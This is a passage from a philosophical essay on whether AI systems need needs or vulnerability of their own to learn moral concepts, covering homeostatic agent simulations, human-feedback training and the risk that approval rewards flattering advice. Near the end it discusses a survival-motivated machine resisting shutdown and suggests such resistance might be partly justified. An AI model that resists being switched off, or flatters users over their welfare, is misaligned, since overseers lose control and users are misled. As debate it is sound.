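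Christov-Moore and colleagues think that concern for others could arise without anyone adding it. An agent that can die does better in the long run if it keeps its options open, and other agents can give it options it wouldn't have alone. Protecting them may therefore protect it. The researchers also suggest that an agent may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. These arguments might explain why a robot would look after a colleague, but one use the researchers have in mind is elderly care. A robot's future may not depend at all on a bedridden man who can't remember its name, even though he needs its care more than a useful colleague does.

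An agent's own state seems to help it read another agent's expressions, much as a girl with a sore arm could connect the word "cruel" to something she had felt. But this relies on both agents showing their needs in the same way, which a robot and a person wouldn't. A program could also learn to read expressions from labelled examples of other agents, without having any needs of its own.

Sharing another's distress could even lead an agent to avoid the sufferer. Atiq noted that people can end empathic distress by looking away. The possessor can't, because its partner's expression is always in view. If it could look away, and its drive depended only on what it saw, looking away might bring it as much reward as sharing its food.

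None of these agents uses language, so the experiments don't test whether a state to protect helps a machine learn a moral word. An agent that shares its partner's hunger might take food from a third agent to feed its partner, and nothing in its drive would represent this as unfair. Researchers could test the proposal on moral concepts by training two machines on the same text, giving only one a state to protect, and comparing their judgements about new cases.

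### What human approval could add

A chatbot may not need needs of its own to learn moral concepts, because people who have needs took part in its training. In the usual procedure, developers collect prompts, including morally sensitive ones such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and have the language model answer each several times. People rank the answers by standards such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

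Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a theory of how this could connect a model's internal states to the world. In their theory, a state that represents something must have a causal connection to that thing and a history of selection or learning that gave the state a function it can fail to perform. Some cells in the brain's visual system meet both conditions. They respond to edges, and evolution gave them the function of detecting edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge has failed to perform its function. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, partly because smoke has no function it could fail to perform.

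They think a language model's causal connection to the world runs through the people who wrote its training text, much as what Putnam meant by "elm" depended on people who could recognise elms. Next-token prediction doesn't seem enough to supply the function, because it is a task about text. Human feedback can supply it because, as Williams also argues, it adds the task of giving true answers, so a model that says something false fails at part of its task.

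Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument on truthfulness, but they also list harmlessness as a standard, so a defender of text-trained models could extend the argument to harm. If people give lower ratings to answers that would hurt someone, the model's states might acquire the function of tracking harm, and its word "harm" would then be about harm even though the model had never been hurt.

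They also mention a way for a model to acquire such a function without feedback. If a user puts a few examples of a task into the prompt, the model will often pick up the task. For example, someone could show a base model five acts labelled as cruel or not cruel and ask about a sixth. Any function the model acquired this way would last only as long as the prompt.

### When approval and welfare come apart

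The people who rank answers read the text but don't see the harm it could cause, so they can reward a mistake they share, as in the lobster example. If an answer recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, someone who doesn't know about the gas may prefer that answer because it is clear and friendly.

People may approve of bad advice even when they will bear the consequences themselves. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to stop speaking to his sister, who hasn't repaid a loan. It tells him that he is right to protect himself, and he rates the answer highly. A year later he misses her and wishes he had rung her. If the developers trained the model on his rating, they trained it on what pleased him that evening, before he came to regret the decision.

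It is therefore unclear whether training gives a model's states the function of tracking harm or of tracking what people disapprove of. A similar question arises about frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that moves. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the state that triggers the snap represents flies or just small dark moving things.

A defender can compare the model to a smoke alarm. The alarm responds to smoke, but people buy it to warn them of fires and judge it by whether it does. Similarly, developers use human rankings because they want to prevent harm, and they would call it a failure if they learned that people had preferred the poisonous recipe. Coelho Mollo and Millière also note that a state can represent something while often being wrong about it. For example, a prey animal may keep mistaking harmless things for predators because these mistakes do it little harm.

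This seems a reasonable defence of the claim that the model's word refers to harm. But a state can have this function and still often be wrong, so the defence doesn't show that the model has mastered the concept.

Approval also doesn't depend on why the model gave an answer. Someone who reads a model's condemnation of the man with the whip will presumably approve, whether the model responded to the pony's pain or to a familiar sentence. Rankings could correct this only if they covered cases like the blade of grass, where responding to pain and responding to familiar wording lead to different answers.

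Training on approval may be better at connecting judgement to conduct. Berg and Kaiser's results for OLMo 2 give some evidence of this, since the model's direction for good and bad affected its choices mainly after developers had trained it on preferred answers. But such training can strengthen a tendency to avoid upsetting people as easily as a tendency to avoid harming them, and someone may have to upset a friend by telling her the truth about her drinking to avoid harming her.

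### A need that nobody feels

Keeping a variable within bounds isn't enough for feeling. A refrigerator also regulates its temperature around a set point, but nobody thinks it feels anything when it gets too warm. Even people don't feel everything their bodies regulate. The body keeps blood calcium within narrow limits without the person being aware of its level.

Man and Damasio don't claim that having a state to protect is enough to give a machine feelings. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think that today's robots lack feelings because the robots don't represent their internal states in a way that would let them experience those states. The agents in the food-sharing simulations do represent their own energy, as a single number, but few people would say that they feel hungry. Sanyal says that his results aren't evidence of empathy or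 consciousness.

For both these agents and a chatbot, the reward is only a number that training uses to change the program. But the agent in the field that runs low on energy also loses the ability to fetch food, which makes it harder to recover. Yoshida and Man call this vulnerability. A chatbot that gives a bad answer can write the next one as easily as before. Vulnerability may be a reason to say that things can go badly for the agent, at least in the sense in which they can go badly for a plant, but it isn't a reason to say that the agent knows what hunger is like.

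If the experience requirement is about how suffering feels, a machine that regulates itself without feeling anything doesn't meet it. Kahane's argument, for example, is about what a person learns from the unpleasantness of her first pain, and such a machine would feel no unpleasantness to learn from. If the requirement is only about motivation, a machine might meet it without feelings, but it might not need a battery to protect either, because training on human approval might be enough.

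### If the machine can suffer

Asada recognises that a robot that behaved morally might have a right to moral treatment in return. But if artificial pain does hurt, a robot that felt it would presumably have a claim on us before it had learned to behave morally, as a baby does.

The training would then need a justification. In the simulation with the field, Yoshida and Man trained their agents for 20 million steps, during which the agents ran low on energy, were injured at random and starved. This is harmless if the agents feel nothing, but if a later version felt hunger, the researchers would be starving it repeatedly to teach it to share. Children also learn about pain by being hurt, but nobody has to arrange their falls. It would be cruel for a parent to burn a child's hand deliberately, even to teach her what "cruel" means.

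A machine motivated to survive could also put people at risk. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that it might resist being switched off. They think a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares some of our priorities. But a person who shares our priorities may still refuse to die for them. If the machine could suffer, its resistance might be partly justified, and its owners would have to weigh its interests against their own safety.

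There is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. Engineers could therefore build a robot with an artificial nervous system, watch it pull its arm away from a flame, and not know whether it had the experience of harm that text lacks or only a reflex. They also would not know whether exposing it to the flame was wrong.
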